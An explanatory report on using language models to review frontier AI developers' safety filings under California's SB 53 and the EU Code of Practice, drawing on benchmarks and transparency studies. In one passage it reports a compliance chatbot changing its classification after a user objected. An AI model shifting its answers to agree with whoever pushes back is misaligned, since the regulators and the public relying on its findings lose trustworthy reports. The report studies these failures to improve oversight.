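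In an isolated government cloud, a hosting company runs B's model on separate servers that B cannot reach. This protects A's report from B but exposes it to the host. If the host is Amazon or Google, it has the same conflict of interest as B, because it also develops advanced models. An American host may also have to hand over data it stores in Europe, because the US CLOUD Act of 2018 covers data that American providers hold abroad. Encrypting the report with the Office's own keys protects it in storage, but the model normally has to process it unencrypted.

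If the Office runs a model on its own machines, no outside company needs to see the text. But it can use B's model this way only if B has released or licensed the weights. Otherwise it must choose a different model, which may be worse at analyzing filings, and hire people to run it. The Office's own network becomes the target for thieves, and its staff can still leak the text.

None of the four options prevents carry-over between cases, or affects whether B's model would judge B's own filings leniently.

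The Office could combine these options, using B's model for public documents and non-confidential versions and keeping unredacted reports on its own machines or with a host that develops no frontier models. Employees' reports should stay out of shared systems. The Office could also tell developers in advance which system will process which filings. Developers can already submit reasoned objections to an outside expert's appointment, and A should have the same chance to object to a vendor before the Office sends it A's report.

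## Turning legal duties into questions a model can answer

A regulator gets more useful answers from a language model by first breaking the law into required elements and then asking about each one separately. The question "Does this framework comply with SB 53?" combines dozens of smaller questions, some legal and some factual, and a bare yes or no gives an official nothing to check.

### The elements in California's law

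California's Business and Professions Code section 22757.12, the part of SB 53 that covers published documents, lists ten topics for a large developer's safety framework. Most combine several duties, which the table separates.

| Topic | Points to ask about separately |
|---|---|
| **1. Standards** | National standards; international standards; industry-consensus best practices |
| **2. Capability thresholds** | How the developer defines them; how it assesses them |
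| **3. Mitigations** | How the developer applies them in response to its assessments |
| **4. Review before decisions** | Review of assessments, and of mitigations, before deployment; the same two before extensive internal use |
| **5. Third parties** | Use in assessing catastrophic risk; use in assessing whether mitigations work |
| **6. Updates** | How the developer revisits the framework; what triggers an update; when a modified model needs new disclosures |
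| **7. Unreleased model weights** | Tampering by insiders; tampering by outsiders; theft by insiders; theft by outsiders |
| **8. Critical safety incidents** | Identifying them; responding to them |
| **9. Internal governance** | How the developer makes sure it carries out these processes |
| **10. Internal use** | Assessing the risk; managing it; models that get around oversight |

Split this way, the ten topics become 25 questions. Another lawyer might arrive at 20 or 30, so the agency should settle its list before it reads any filings.

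The requirements for the transparency report are simpler. Every frontier developer must give its website, a way to contact it, and the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and general restrictions on use. Large developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, how far outside evaluators were involved, and the other steps they took to follow their framework. A developer may put this information in a system card, so software that looks only for a document called "transparency report" will flag gaps that don't exist.

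The list should include only provisions that bind someone. *OmniCompliance-100K* (2026), a dataset that matches real cases to legal rules, has an entry that treats a finding from SB 53's preamble as a rule and labels the model card for Mistral's Mixtral 8x7B a violation. But a legislative finding creates no duty, and Mistral released that model in late 2023, two years before the law took effect. Section 22757.12 encourages developers to match or exceed industry best practice in their transparency reports but expressly does not require it.

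### The elements in the EU's documents

The European Commission's *Model Documentation Form* already resembles a checklist. It assigns each field to one or more recipients: the AI Office, national authorities, and companies that build products on the model. The correct answer can depend on the recipient, so the AI Office receives the amount of training computation to at least two significant figures, such as 2.4×10²⁵ operations, while national authorities receive only the order of magnitude. Ordinary code can check this precision without a language model. The Form also recommends lengths for many answers, from 20 words on the model's architecture to 400 on its training process, but a shorter answer is not a violation.

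A response to the AI Office can comply with the Code even if some fields are blank. The European Commission's *Transparency Chapter* requires developers that sign the Code to hold all the information in the Form, but they don't have to use the Form. Because the AI Office receives items only on request, the software should compare a response with the request, not with the whole Form. "N/A" is also a valid answer in some fields. A developer may enter it for energy use if a hardware or computing supplier hasn't provided critical information, but should then say what kind of information is missing. The checklist should include a check for that explanation whenever the energy field is marked "N/A".

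The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* sets out what the Code's safety framework must contain:

- the points during development at which the developer runs lighter tests, with reasons
- the criteria for deciding whether a risk is acceptable, including measurable risk tiers, with reasons
- the mitigations the developer would need at each tier
- estimates of when its models will pass the highest tier that any of them has reached
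- whether and how outsiders, including governments, influence decisions to proceed
- who is responsible for assessing and limiting risk
- how the developer updates the framework

The framework must also give a high-level description of the developer's processes for assessing and mitigating risk. This requirement alone could generate more questions than the whole list. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for developers, interprets it as requiring developers to explain how they will meet five of the chapter's ten commitments.

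The Model Report covers the model's design and behaviour, the reasons for judging its risks acceptable, the test results and mitigations behind that judgement, outside evaluators' reports, and changes in the risk landscape. Some elements are conditional. If outside evaluators tested the model, the developer must explain why it chose them. If none did, it must show either that the model is as safe as an earlier one or that it searched early and found nobody qualified. A single list of required items would mark one of these explanations as missing in every report, so the checklist needs branches. It also needs a branch for interim reports, which developers may file first and which cover only the reasons for proceeding and the risk landscape.

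| Subject | California SB 53 | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|
| **Risks** | Biological and similar weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, serious crimes committed by an AI on its own | Biological and similar weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, harmful manipulation |
| **Thresholds** | Describe the approach | Measurable tiers, at least one not yet reached, with forecasts |
| **Outside assessment** | Describe the approach; summarise the extent for each model | Required, with two exceptions; attach available reports |
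| **Security** | Describe how the developer protects unreleased weights | Name the attackers it defends against; list all mitigations |
| **Incident handling** | A topic in the framework | A separate commitment |
| **Revisions** | Publish material modifications with a justification | Changelog with reasons, version number and date |
| **Test samples** | None | At least five random samples from each relevant test |

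One document can serve both the Code and California's SB 53. METR's template marks which passages come from each, and its November 2025 version aims to satisfy both. But a regulator should keep separate lists of required elements and link those that match, because a sentence that satisfies California's duty to "describe" may fall short of the Code's duty to act. New York's requirements are more detailed and need their own list.

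### Four levels of question

The table applies the four levels of question to California's fifth topic, the use of third parties.

| Level | Question | Evidence that would settle it | Who can answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Present** | Does the framework describe how the developer approaches using third parties to assess catastrophic risks? Does it do so for the effectiveness of mitigations? | The framework | A language model, with an official confirming each gap |
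| **Specific** | Does it say what third parties will assess, when, and with what access? Does the developer bind itself to use them? | The framework, compared with written examples | A language model proposes; an official decides |
| **Consistent** | Does the outside testing described for each new model match the framework? | Transparency reports, system cards, evaluators' own reports | A language model finds possible conflicts; a specialist judges them |
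| **True** | Did the third parties do the work, with the access and independence described? | Contracts, access logs, interviews with evaluators | Investigators or auditors |

Suppose a framework's only sentence on the subject is "We may engage outside experts, as appropriate, to inform our risk assessments." It mentions third parties in connection with risk, so the first element is present. It doesn't mention testing whether mitigations work, so the second is missing. It also isn't specific, because the developer hasn't said what the experts would do or promised to hire any.

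However, the sentence scores well at the third level, consistency. Whether the next system card describes five outside evaluations or none, it can't contradict the framework, because the developer committed to nothing specific. Vague commitments are the hardest to show were broken, so an official should read a clean result on consistency alongside the result on specificity.

Even the first level can require a legal decision. Section 22757.12 requires a developer to describe how it "approaches" using third parties, and it is unclear whether a framework that says the developer doesn't use any has met that requirement. A lawyer should decide this once and write the answer into the checklist. Otherwise, the model may treat the same statement differently from one filing to the next.

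None of the four levels tests whether the arrangement is any good. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, point out that a developer could commit to outside audits and then choose auditors without enough expertise or independence. Its statements could still be present, specific, consistent and true. California's text sets no qualifications for third parties, but the Code requires evaluators to have significant expertise in the risk, suitable information security, and no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer. For EU filings, the checklist can therefore ask for evidence of each qualification.

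### Drafting the checklist

Splitting compound duties makes answers easier to check, but the parts should stay linked to the original duty. A framework that covers theft of weights by outsiders but not tampering by insiders has a gap in one part of the seventh topic. The software shouldn't report the whole topic as missing, and a lawyer should decide whether the gap breaks the law.

A checklist should also word its questions positively, so that "yes" always means the element is present. *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* (Tao, Kahraman and colleagues, 2026) examined 12 tools that help companies work out their duties under the Act. One asked yes-or-no questions with confusing double negatives.

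"Missing" and "thin" need separate definitions because they lead to different actions: a missing element may be a violation, while a thin one usually calls for a follow-up question. Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025), in *AI Transparency Atlas*, had language models sort model documentation into "detailed", "mentioned" and "absent". Stelling and colleagues used a finer scale with seven steps from 0% to 100%, but they acknowledge that the line between "partially addressed" (25%) and "moderately addressed" (50%) isn't always sharp. For a first check, a regulator will get more use from a few labels with clear boundaries and real examples:

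- "Present" means that the filing addresses the element and that a reader can tell what the developer does or will do.
- "Thin" means that the filing mentions the subject without telling the reader that.
- "Missing" means that the filing and its companion documents don't address the element at all.
- "Redacted" means that the developer has removed text where the answer would probably be.
- "Not applicable" means that a stated exception applies, and the answer must identify it.
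- "Cannot tell" means that the file doesn't settle the question, and the answer must say why.

For a California document, reviewers can ask the model whether the developer has explained each redaction and whether the law allows the reason given. The law requires this explanation only as far as the protected interests permit, so a brief one may still be lawful. In an EU Model Report, any redaction is worth questioning unless it was made because of a national security law.

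The model should support every answer of "present" or "thin" with a verbatim quotation and its location. Stelling and colleagues published quotations and their reasoning for all 780 combinations of developer and criterion so that readers could check the scores. Software can search the file for each quotation and reject any that isn't there, but a genuine quotation may still fail to support the answer, as with Elsa's forced citations. When the model answers that something is missing, which no quotation can prove, it should list the sections it searched and quote the closest passage it found.

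A "cannot tell" answer is useful only if it gives a reason. Tao and colleagues collected 48 reports from eight of the tools and found that, on average, 65% of the sentences contained a hedging expression such as "may" or "likely". Some of that caution was justified, but the reports often did not separate uncertainty about the facts from conditions in the law. They recommend that a tool state its current conclusion, name the unresolved fact, and explain how that fact would change the answer. For the fifth topic, a good answer might be: "The current answer is 'thin'. The framework mentions outside experts but refers to a testing policy that is not in the file. If that policy commits the developer to outside tests, the answer becomes 'present'."

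Tao and colleagues also saw a chatbot change its classification of an AI system after the user objected. Another answer changed when they ran the same prompt on a different model. An agency should therefore record the model version and ask each question in a new session. An official who disagrees with an answer should record their own separately, because arguing with the model may only lead it to agree with them.

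The results shouldn't be combined into a single percentage. Two of the tools that Tao and colleagues studied gave compliance scores whose basis was often unclear. With 25 equally weighted questions, a framework that omits only its response to incidents would score 96%, the same as one that omits only international standards. Raza, Radwan and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models*, recommend reporting each dimension separately for this reason, and never counting "not applicable" as a failure.

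Legal requirements should also stay separate from good practice. Stelling and colleagues took their 65 criteria from aviation, nuclear power and other high-risk industries and describe them as aspirational. Mamirov and colleagues took as their baseline the AI Act's Annex IV, which concerns high-risk AI systems. The documentation duties for general-purpose models are in Annexes XI and XII. A regulator can learn from both projects, but a low score on either wouldn't show that a developer broke the law.

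### Preparing the file

Developers can edit their websites, and section 22757.12 doesn't require them to keep old frameworks online. The agency should save its own copy of each document and record the web address and the date and time it was saved. It should also compute a hash, a short code that changes if even one character of the file does. If the hash still matches later, nobody has altered the agency's copy. Someone should also check that the copy includes expandable sections and attachments, because a hash doesn't show whether the copy was complete.

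The next step is to extract the text, which can introduce errors that look like the developer's. Simple software often loses superscript formatting, which turns the Form's example of 2.4×10²⁵ operations into "2.4x1025", or about 2,500. Tables may lose the link between a number and its column heading, and only the caption of a chart may survive. METR's template marks the legal source of each passage visually, so a text-only copy loses that information. The agency can keep an image of every page beside the text, have a model that reads images transcribe tables and charts, and have a person check any number that matters. If a result appears only in a chart, asking the developer for the figures is safer than estimating them from the image.

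The file must also include companion documents. California lets developers place a transparency report inside a larger document, and the Code lets a Model Report refer to earlier filings. For each model, the agency should link the framework in force on the release date, the transparency report or system card, any outside evaluators' reports, and the policies these documents cite. It should also save the linked pages, because links break. When a companion document isn't in the file, the model should answer "cannot tell" rather than "missing".

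Sometimes it isn't obvious which document to assess. Anthropic, for example, published a Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025 but also had a Responsible Scaling Policy. Stelling and colleagues assessed the Responsible Scaling Policy because it was more comprehensive. An official must instead establish which document the developer relies on to satisfy the law, asking the developer if necessary.

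### Vague legal terms

Words such as "material" and "appropriate" don't have a fixed factual meaning that a model could look up. SB 53 bans "materially false or misleading" statements and also requires developers to justify material modifications, so comparing versions requires a separate test of what counts as material. The Code defines "appropriate" as "suitable and necessary to achieve the intended purpose" of assessing or mitigating systemic risk, but the reader must still judge what is suitable. An agency that asks a model whether a safeguard is appropriate is therefore asking it to make the legal judgement.

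Each question should ask the model for the facts behind a legal judgement. For example, the Code requires lighter tests at "appropriate" points during development. A model can list the points the developer chose, extract the developer's reasons, and note whether the points depend on time, computing power or new capabilities. An official can then decide whether the tests are frequent enough.

Regulators can also make vague duties more concrete by publishing how they interpret them. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) analyses the wording, context and purpose of the duty to define clear responsibilities for risk, and supplies a detailed checklist. The Code also contains some factual tests. For example, the executive who monitors risk management must not also run core business such as research or product development. A model can check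 a filing for that executive's other duties much more easily than it can decide whether responsibilities are "clear".

Legal definitions can change, so each answer should record the version of the law and checklist it is based on, and a later definition shouldn't alter the verdict on an earlier filing. California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14* requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend each year, starting by 1 January 2027, whether to update definitions such as "frontier model" and "frontier developer".

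### The case for machine-readable filings

Much of this preparation would be unnecessary if developers filed structured data along with their prose. The SB 53 finding in *OmniCompliance-100K* calls for "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting", but section 22757.12 prescribes no common format. Mamirov and colleagues found 947 different section names in documentation for five frontier models and 100 models on Hugging Face, a model-sharing platform. Usage information alone appeared under 97 names. They propose that developers also publish a file in JSON, a standard format for labelled data, with 20 to 30 core fields such as the model's version, intended use, test results and known limitations. They suggest supplementing existing documents because developers might not adopt another complete documentation standard.

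The EU's Form already has fixed fields, but a fillable document is harder to process than a data file with a stable label for every answer. A regulator could start with the easiest parts: dates, version numbers, links between documents, test results as tables, and a permanent number for each commitment. Software could then find those items by their labels, and officials could follow a commitment even after the developer moved or reworded it.

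Martino Lena (2026) proposes in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* that the structure should also cover judgement calls. She argues that the Code largely lets developers decide what counts as relevant and how to describe it. Under her proposal, the AI Office would keep a public list of the points at which developers make value-laden choices, and developers would record each choice and the principles behind it. Her first example comes from OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra. When the model refused a task in a test of dangerous capabilities, OpenAI counted the refusal as a success because it preferred overestimating the model's abilities to missing one. A field for how developers treat refusals would let the Office compare OpenAI's choice with those of other developers.

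A drawback of structured filings is that they make it easier to look complete. A developer can fill every field with generic text, just as it could copy METR's public-domain template and delete the bracketed reminder to justify its choice of test points. With fixed fields, checking that an answer is present would be almost trivial, and reviewers would spend more of their time checking whether the answers are specific. Some important explanations won't fit into fields, such as why several weak safeguards together make a risk acceptable. Regulators would still need the prose, and would have to check that it agrees with the data file.

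## Checking documents for missing or thin disclosures

Once an agency has a checklist and a complete file, a language model can work through the questions one at a time. Xu, Wang and Tan (2026), in *ES-Trace*, describe a procedure that a regulator could adapt. Their software searched the documentation of 26 code-writing models for evidence on 20 topics, including consent to the use of training data, workers' pay and energy use. It has five steps:

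1. The software retrieves the relevant text. It gives the model most documents whole, but from long technical papers it selects only the tables and the paragraphs around certain keywords.
2. The model answers five yes-or-no questions about each topic in each document. They start with whether the document mentions the topic at all and end with whether it offers something a reader can check, such as a link or a figure.
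3. For every "yes", the model quotes a passage, and ordinary code confirms that the passage is in the source.
4. Further automatic checks change a "yes" to "no" if the quotation clearly doesn't support it, for example because it comes from a bibliography entry.
5. The score is the number of "yes" answers before the first "no", from 0 to 5.

Other projects have several models answer the questions in the second step and take a majority vote. A regulator could instead send an official every question the models disagree on.

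Retrieval mistakes affect the score. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that a keyword search can miss a passage that uses different words, so their scores for technical papers are minimums. A search for "third-party evaluators" might skip a paragraph about "external red-teamers". A regulator can often avoid this problem by giving the model the whole document. The model in ES-Trace accepts about 256,000 tokens (word fragments) at once, and a 120-page system card would probably take up less than half of that. Retrieval is still necessary for a file with many documents.

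Yes-or-no questions also seem to produce more reliable answers than graded ones. In *ResearchRubrics* (2025), a test of AI-written research reports, agreement between AI and human graders was 0.72 to 0.76 (where 1 is perfect) when they could only pass or fail an item, and 0.53 to 0.57 when they could also give partial credit. Some of that gap arises because three options leave more room to disagree than two. A regulator can still use the label "thin" by deriving it from yes-or-no answers. For example, a disclosure is thin if the framework mentions outside testing but the model answers "no" when asked whether the framework specifies who will test, what they will test or when.

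### AIReg-Bench: how closely models match legal experts

*AIReg-Bench* (Marino, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models judge compliance with the EU AI Act as people with legal training do. The researchers used gpt-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, to invent AI systems for eight high-risk uses, such as exam proctoring, credit scoring and emergency dispatch, and then to write 120 excerpts of technical documentation, each about one system and one article of the Act. They steered a third of the excerpts towards compliance and the rest towards particular breaches.

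Three legal experts from a team of six law students, graduates and qualified lawyers read each excerpt and scored the probability that the system complied on a scale from 1 (very low) to 5 (very high). Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.651, which Marino and colleagues call moderate and too low for strong conclusions. Much of the disagreement came from one expert who tended to score low and another who tended to score high. Without those two, alpha rises to 0.786. The widest split concerned risk management in a credit-scoring system, which one expert scored 1 and the other two scored 5.

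Ten models then scored the same excerpts, given the text of the relevant article. The table shows each model's agreement with the median score of the three experts, measured by a weighted form of Cohen's kappa that penalises larger differences more. If the experts' median is 1, an answer of 5 is penalised 16 times as much as an answer of 2.

| Model | Agreement (weighted kappa) | Same score as experts | Too lenient | Too strict |
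|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.863 | 60.0% | 10.0% | 30.0% |
| GPT-5 | 0.849 | 57.5% | 16.7% | 25.8% |
| Grok 4 | 0.829 | 58.3% | 30.8% | 10.8% |
| GPT-4o | 0.775 | 52.5% | 42.5% | 5.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.772 | 46.7% | 20.0% | 33.3% |
| Grok 3 mini | 0.730 | 53.3% | 42.5% | 4.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.729 | 41.7% | 22.5% | 35.8% |
| o3 | 0.723 | 38.3% | 20.8% | 40.8% |
| Gemma 3 | 0.696 | 40.0% | 39.2% | 20.8% |
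| o3 mini | 0.624 | 44.2% | 54.2% | 1.7% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro's kappa of 0.863 isn't directly comparable with the experts' alpha of 0.651. Alpha measures how well individual experts agree with each other, while kappa here measures how well the model agrees with the experts' median, which hides outliers. On the credit-scoring excerpt the median is 5, so a model that answered 5 would match it exactly even though one expert saw a probable breach.

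Marino and colleagues also ran a fairer test on 60 excerpts, judging whether a model could replace one of the experts by how close its scores were to those of the other experts. By this measure, Gemini 2.5 Pro could replace any of the three experts, GPT-5 and Grok 4 could each replace two, and the other seven models could replace none.

For a regulator, the direction of the errors matters as much as their number. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 have almost the same kappa, but GPT-4o usually erred in the developer's favour, while Sonnet 4 more often erred against the developer. The worst case was o3 mini, which was more lenient than the median expert on 65 excerpts and stricter on only two. An agency that used it to choose filings for closer review would miss many of the weak ones.

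Telling a model to be strict didn't solve this. When the researchers asked GPT-4o for "harsh" and "critical" scores, its average leniency fell from 0.46 points to 0.13, but its kappa also fell, from 0.775 to 0.722, so it became stricter without getting better at telling good excerpts from bad ones. Withholding the text of the law reduced kappa more, to 0.654, so a regulator should always include the relevant provision in the prompt. Training on legal material didn't substitute for general ability either. Saul-54B, an open model specialised in law, scored 0.596, below all ten general-purpose models.

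Majority voting can fail when models make the same mistakes. GPT-4o, o3 mini and Grok 3 mini agreed closely with each other, with kappas between 0.77 and 0.92, but all three were too lenient, so a panel of them would often vote unanimously for the same wrong answer. An agency should therefore compare each model's answers with human answers to find its errors before choosing a panel, and shouldn't treat a unanimous vote as proof.

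### Invented excerpts are weak evidence about frontier filings

Marino and colleagues invented their documents because almost no real technical documentation under the Act is public, and paying experts to write it would have cost too much. The experts who rated the excerpts found most of them realistic, with a median plausibility of 4 out of 5, but a realistic excerpt can still be much easier to judge than a real filing.

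Each excerpt was a short text on a single article, and any breach was in that text. A safety framework covers dozens of elements, refers to other documents and may contain redactions. Its writers also have good reason to remove or soften anything that looks like a breach, whereas gpt-4.1-mini was instructed to include one. Because most of the excerpts were meant to fall short, the benchmark is a poor measure of how many false flags a model would raise in filings where most elements are present.

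The excerpts concerned five articles of the Act on high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. The benchmark doesn't cover frontier developers' duties, which are in a separate chapter of the Act and in the Code of Practice.

The benchmark required models to judge overall compliance, which a regulator would leave to its officials. Models may be more accurate on simpler questions, such as whether a framework names an outside tester.

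All ten models date from 2025 or earlier, and nobody appears to have published a rerun with newer ones. Newer models might well do better, but this benchmark could show only part of the improvement, because experts disagree so much that some of a model's apparent errors are reasonable readings of the law.

The closest test of a newer model is *Are LLM Assistants Regulatory Ready?* (Virgolin, Haszprunar and Regenold, 2026), which compared five specialised assistants with three general-purpose systems, two of them based on GPT-5.5, on 110 questions about the AI Act. Only two of the specialised assistants consistently beat the general-purpose systems. The questions tested knowledge of the Act rather than the ability to find gaps in a filing, but the results are a reason not to assume that a product built for compliance work is better at it.

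### Results on real documents

ES-Trace provides better evidence for simple questions, because its documents are real and people checked a sample of its scores. Two of its authors, both PhD students in software engineering, answered the same five questions without seeing the model's answers. On the 80 cases both scored, they agreed with each other 79% of the time, and the model agreed with them 69% of the time. Across all 230 sampled cases, after adjustment for how Xu and colleagues chose them, the model matched the human score 76% of the time, with a weighted kappa of 0.83.

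The researchers found no statistically significant difference between the model's agreement with people and people's agreement with each other. This doesn't show that the model is as good as a person, because with only 80 shared cases, the results are compatible with a kappa up to 0.19 lower than the human one, which would be a large gap.

The model was Gemma 4 31B, a mid-sized open model that an agency could run on its own machines. An agency that keeps unredacted filings away from outside companies may therefore lose less accuracy than expected, at least on questions this simple.

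Models do worse when the question is vague. In *Automated Analysis of Global AI Safety Initiatives*, Semitsu, Kiribuchi and Zenitani (2026) had five open models compare real AI safety policy documents. The researchers work at Japan's AI Safety Institute, so their needs are close to a regulator's. The models scored the similarity of two documents from 0 to 5 on each of 15 topics. Three experts also scored two of the pairs, and the models' scores differed from theirs by between one and two points on average, although the experts generally agreed closely with each other. The models and experts worked from the same extracted material, so the gap came from judgement, not retrieval.

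Semitsu and colleagues recommend combining several models because the choice of model changed the results so much. But a regulator could gain more by asking questions that have clear answers, such as "Does each policy cover theft by insiders?", instead of "How similar are these policies on security?"

### "Not in the model card" doesn't mean "not disclosed"

The main finding of Xu and colleagues is that many disclosures missing from model cards appear in the documents the cards link to. When ES-Trace read only the model cards, it found no evidence for 55% of the combinations of model and topic. When it also read the linked documents, including technical papers, dataset descriptions, code repositories and pages about the publisher, that share fell to 34%, which means the linked documents filled nearly four in ten of the apparent gaps.

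Carbon emissions are an extreme case. Hugging Face, which hosts the models, has a dedicated field for them, but all 26 model cards left it out. The average score for emissions was 0.19 out of 5 in the model cards and 1.88 in the technical papers. A program that checked only that field would have found no emissions disclosures.

Most of the extra evidence came from links that publishers had entered as structured data, which software can follow automatically. Searching more widely helped much less with topics that developers rarely write about. For workers' pay, working conditions and legal employment, 58% to 85% of models still had no evidence after the full search.

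The percentages come from code-writing models and ethical sourcing, so they don't predict how many gaps would disappear from a frontier developer's filings, but the lesson about scope still applies. A regulator's software should report "not found in these documents", list the documents it searched, and keep "not disclosed" for cases where someone has checked every place the information could properly be. If the law requires an item to be in a particular document, the software should also record where it found the item, so a lawyer can decide whether the location matters.

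### What the two kinds of error look like

Software can wrongly report a disclosure as missing when it finds a document but doesn't read it. Xu and colleagues describe a tool from OWASP, a software security group, that lists an AI model's components and documentation. For OLMo 2, an open model, the tool recorded the link to the technical paper but reported energy consumption as missing, even though the paper gives a figure of 131 megawatt-hours for training the 7-billion-parameter version.

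ES-Trace itself marked a disclosure as present when it was clearly missing. The model card for StarCoder2-15B links to a paper that reports carbon emissions only for the two smaller models in the series, with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters; the figure for the largest model was promised for later. ES-Trace still gave StarCoder2-15B the top score for emissions, based on a real quotation with exact figures for the smaller models.

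Frontier developers' documents create the same risk because one system card can cover several models, as Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 does. If a developer tested only the larger of two models for help with biological weapons, a program might quote the result and mark the element as present for both. So each answer should name the model and version that the quoted passage describes, and the software should reject the quotation if they don't match the model and version being checked.

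Links can also lead to the wrong place. Two model cards in the Qwen series pointed to code repositories that their owners had since renamed and rewritten for a later generation of models. Even when the links are right, the documents can disagree. The card for Code Llama 34B reports 65.3 tonnes of emissions for training nine models, while the technical paper reports 228.55 tonnes for 12 models because the developer updated the paper after releasing more of them. ES-Trace uses the highest score from any document, which makes sense for measuring disclosure but would hide a contradiction from a regulator.

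These mismatches barely changed the study's averages. Removing the evidence about other models in the same release lowered the mean score from 2.71 to 2.70. But a regulator makes decisions about individual developers, so a mistake that has little effect on the average can still matter.

If a reviewer wrongly marks a disclosure as missing, the developer will soon correct the error by replying with the page number, but it has no reason to complain when a disclosure is wrongly marked as present.

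### How well people do the same job

Human reviewers also make mistakes, so a model's error rate is hard to interpret without a human error rate for comparison. Two projects have scored frontier developers by hand on a large scale.

Stelling and colleagues, at the nonprofit SaferAI, scored 12 companies' safety frameworks on 65 criteria. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that matched the best of the 12 on every criterion would score 54%. Seven companies scored zero on involving internal auditors, and every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept.

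Their published reasons run to more than 100,000 words, or about 130 for each score. A regulator could test a language model on this material by hiding the scores and checking whether the model finds the same passages. However, the published answers may be in the model's training data. One researcher also scored each criterion before two others reviewed the result, so there are no independent scores for measuring how far people agree. SaferAI also helped write the framework of G42, which came third.

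*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) rated 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators of transparency. Two people scored each item independently, and they agreed on 89.4% of the 1,300 items. Companies met about 31% of the indicators before they could respond, so the scorers would agree on roughly 57% of items by chance, which puts kappa at about 0.75. That is a reasonable target for a model that answers yes-or-no questions about public documents.

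The companies' replies changed the results more than such high agreement might suggest. On average, each company clarified, corrected or updated its disclosures on 18.9 indicators, and its score rose by 9.7 points. Some of the replies contained new information, so the changes don't all reflect scorers' errors. Still, they are a good reason to send a developer the list of apparent gaps before drawing conclusions from it.

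Wan and colleagues also tested an AI agent, a program that lets a model search and read on its own. They built it on Anthropic's Claude 4 and had it look for information on the six companies that hadn't submitted their own reports. Compared with the human team, the agent missed relevant information on an average of 8 of the 100 indicators per company but found additional information on 13. For five of the six companies, the agent's additional findings outnumbered its misses.

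The agent's advantage came mainly from finding facts scattered across many web pages, such as usage policies. It did worse on indicators about how companies build their models, missing up to eight per company and adding at most one. The researchers think this is because the answers require close reading of a few long documents. Safety frameworks and system cards also require close reading, so the agent's overall result probably overstates how well it would review them.

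The agent also returned irrelevant material that looked relevant, while the human team's errors were mostly omissions. Wan and colleagues don't report how often the agent did this, but they note that rejecting such material often took deep expertise. An agency without that expertise would have no good way to separate the agent's extra discoveries from the irrelevant material.

### Automated scores without a human comparison

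Mamirov and colleagues built a fully automatic version of this kind of scoring, the AI Transparency Atlas. For each topic, their software searches the web for a model's documentation and gives the results to three language models, which vote on how complete the disclosure is. Scoring 50 models cost less than $3. The scores suggest large gaps in safety information, with the 50 models losing 74% of the available points for tests of deceptive behaviour and 58% for child safety.

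The researchers call the pipeline validated because it ran successfully on many kinds of models. They don't compare its scores with human scores in their account of the method and results, so it isn't clear how many of the gaps are real. A web search may also fail to return the right page of a long system card, and all three voting models would then mark the information as absent.

Human-scored projects reached very different conclusions about at least one company, xAI. The Atlas puts it among the leaders, at about 80%. Wan and colleagues gave it 14 out of 100, the joint lowest score in their index, and Stelling and colleagues gave its framework 16%. These scores can differ without any being wrong, because the Atlas gives most weight to safety tests, the index also asks about training data, computing power and business use, and Stelling and colleagues looked only at the framework. But an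 official who saw only one score could conclude that xAI's disclosures were among the best or among the worst, depending on which score it was.

Commercial compliance checkers are even less useful for this task. Of the 12 tools that Tao and colleagues examined, only two used AI, and both were chatbots. Eight were questionnaires in which a company describes its own system, so they don't check the answers against any documents. The tools covered the Act's risk categories fairly consistently but covered duties such as data governance and cybersecurity less consistently. Tao and colleagues conclude that the checkers are suitable only for early orientation and may give companies a false sense of compliance. A regulator that wants software to read filings will probably have to build it from general-purpose models and test it on filings that its own staff have already scored.

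## What automated privacy-policy review teaches

Researchers have been testing software that reads privacy policies for more than a decade, longer than for any other disclosure required by law. A privacy policy sets out what personal data a company collects and whom it shares the data with. Since 2004, a California law has in effect required websites across the United States to have one, and the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in force since 2018, lists what companies must disclose. The research is useful to an AI regulator mainly because some researchers also checked whether companies' statements were true.

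### From hand-labelled policies to language models

Early programs needed labelled examples to learn from. *The Creation and Analysis of a Website Privacy Policy Corpus* (Wilson, Schaub and colleagues, 2016) describes OPP-115, a set of 115 policies from American websites labelled by law students. Three students independently read each policy, taking an average of 72 minutes each, and sorted its statements into ten categories, such as data security or sharing with third parties. The work took more than 400 hours in total and produced about 23,000 labels.

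Agreement between the students varied by category. Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for three or more raters, was 0.91 for statements about Do Not Track, a browser setting, but only 0.55 for how long a company keeps data. Similarly, the best of three simple classifiers made no mistakes on Do Not Track but found only 12% of the passages on data retention. The students had labelled 370 retention practices and only 90 for Do Not Track, so a shortage of examples doesn't explain the difference. Do Not Track is probably easier because companies nearly always call it by its name. In a safety framework, software should likewise find "red-teaming" more easily than a developer's reasons for accepting a risk.

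Two years later, *Polisis* (Harkous, Fawaz and colleagues, 2018) used neural networks to make better use of the same labels. The software first learned which words have similar meanings, such as "erase" and "delete", from 130,000 unlabelled policies. It then learned the categories from 65 of the OPP-115 policies, and the researchers tested it on the other 50. One version had an average precision of 87% and recall of 83%, but these figures give equal weight to recognising that a category is present and recognising that it is absent. Absence is easy to recognise when a category is rare, and this can raise the average. A classifier with 70% precision on presence would score 84% if its precision on absence were 98%.

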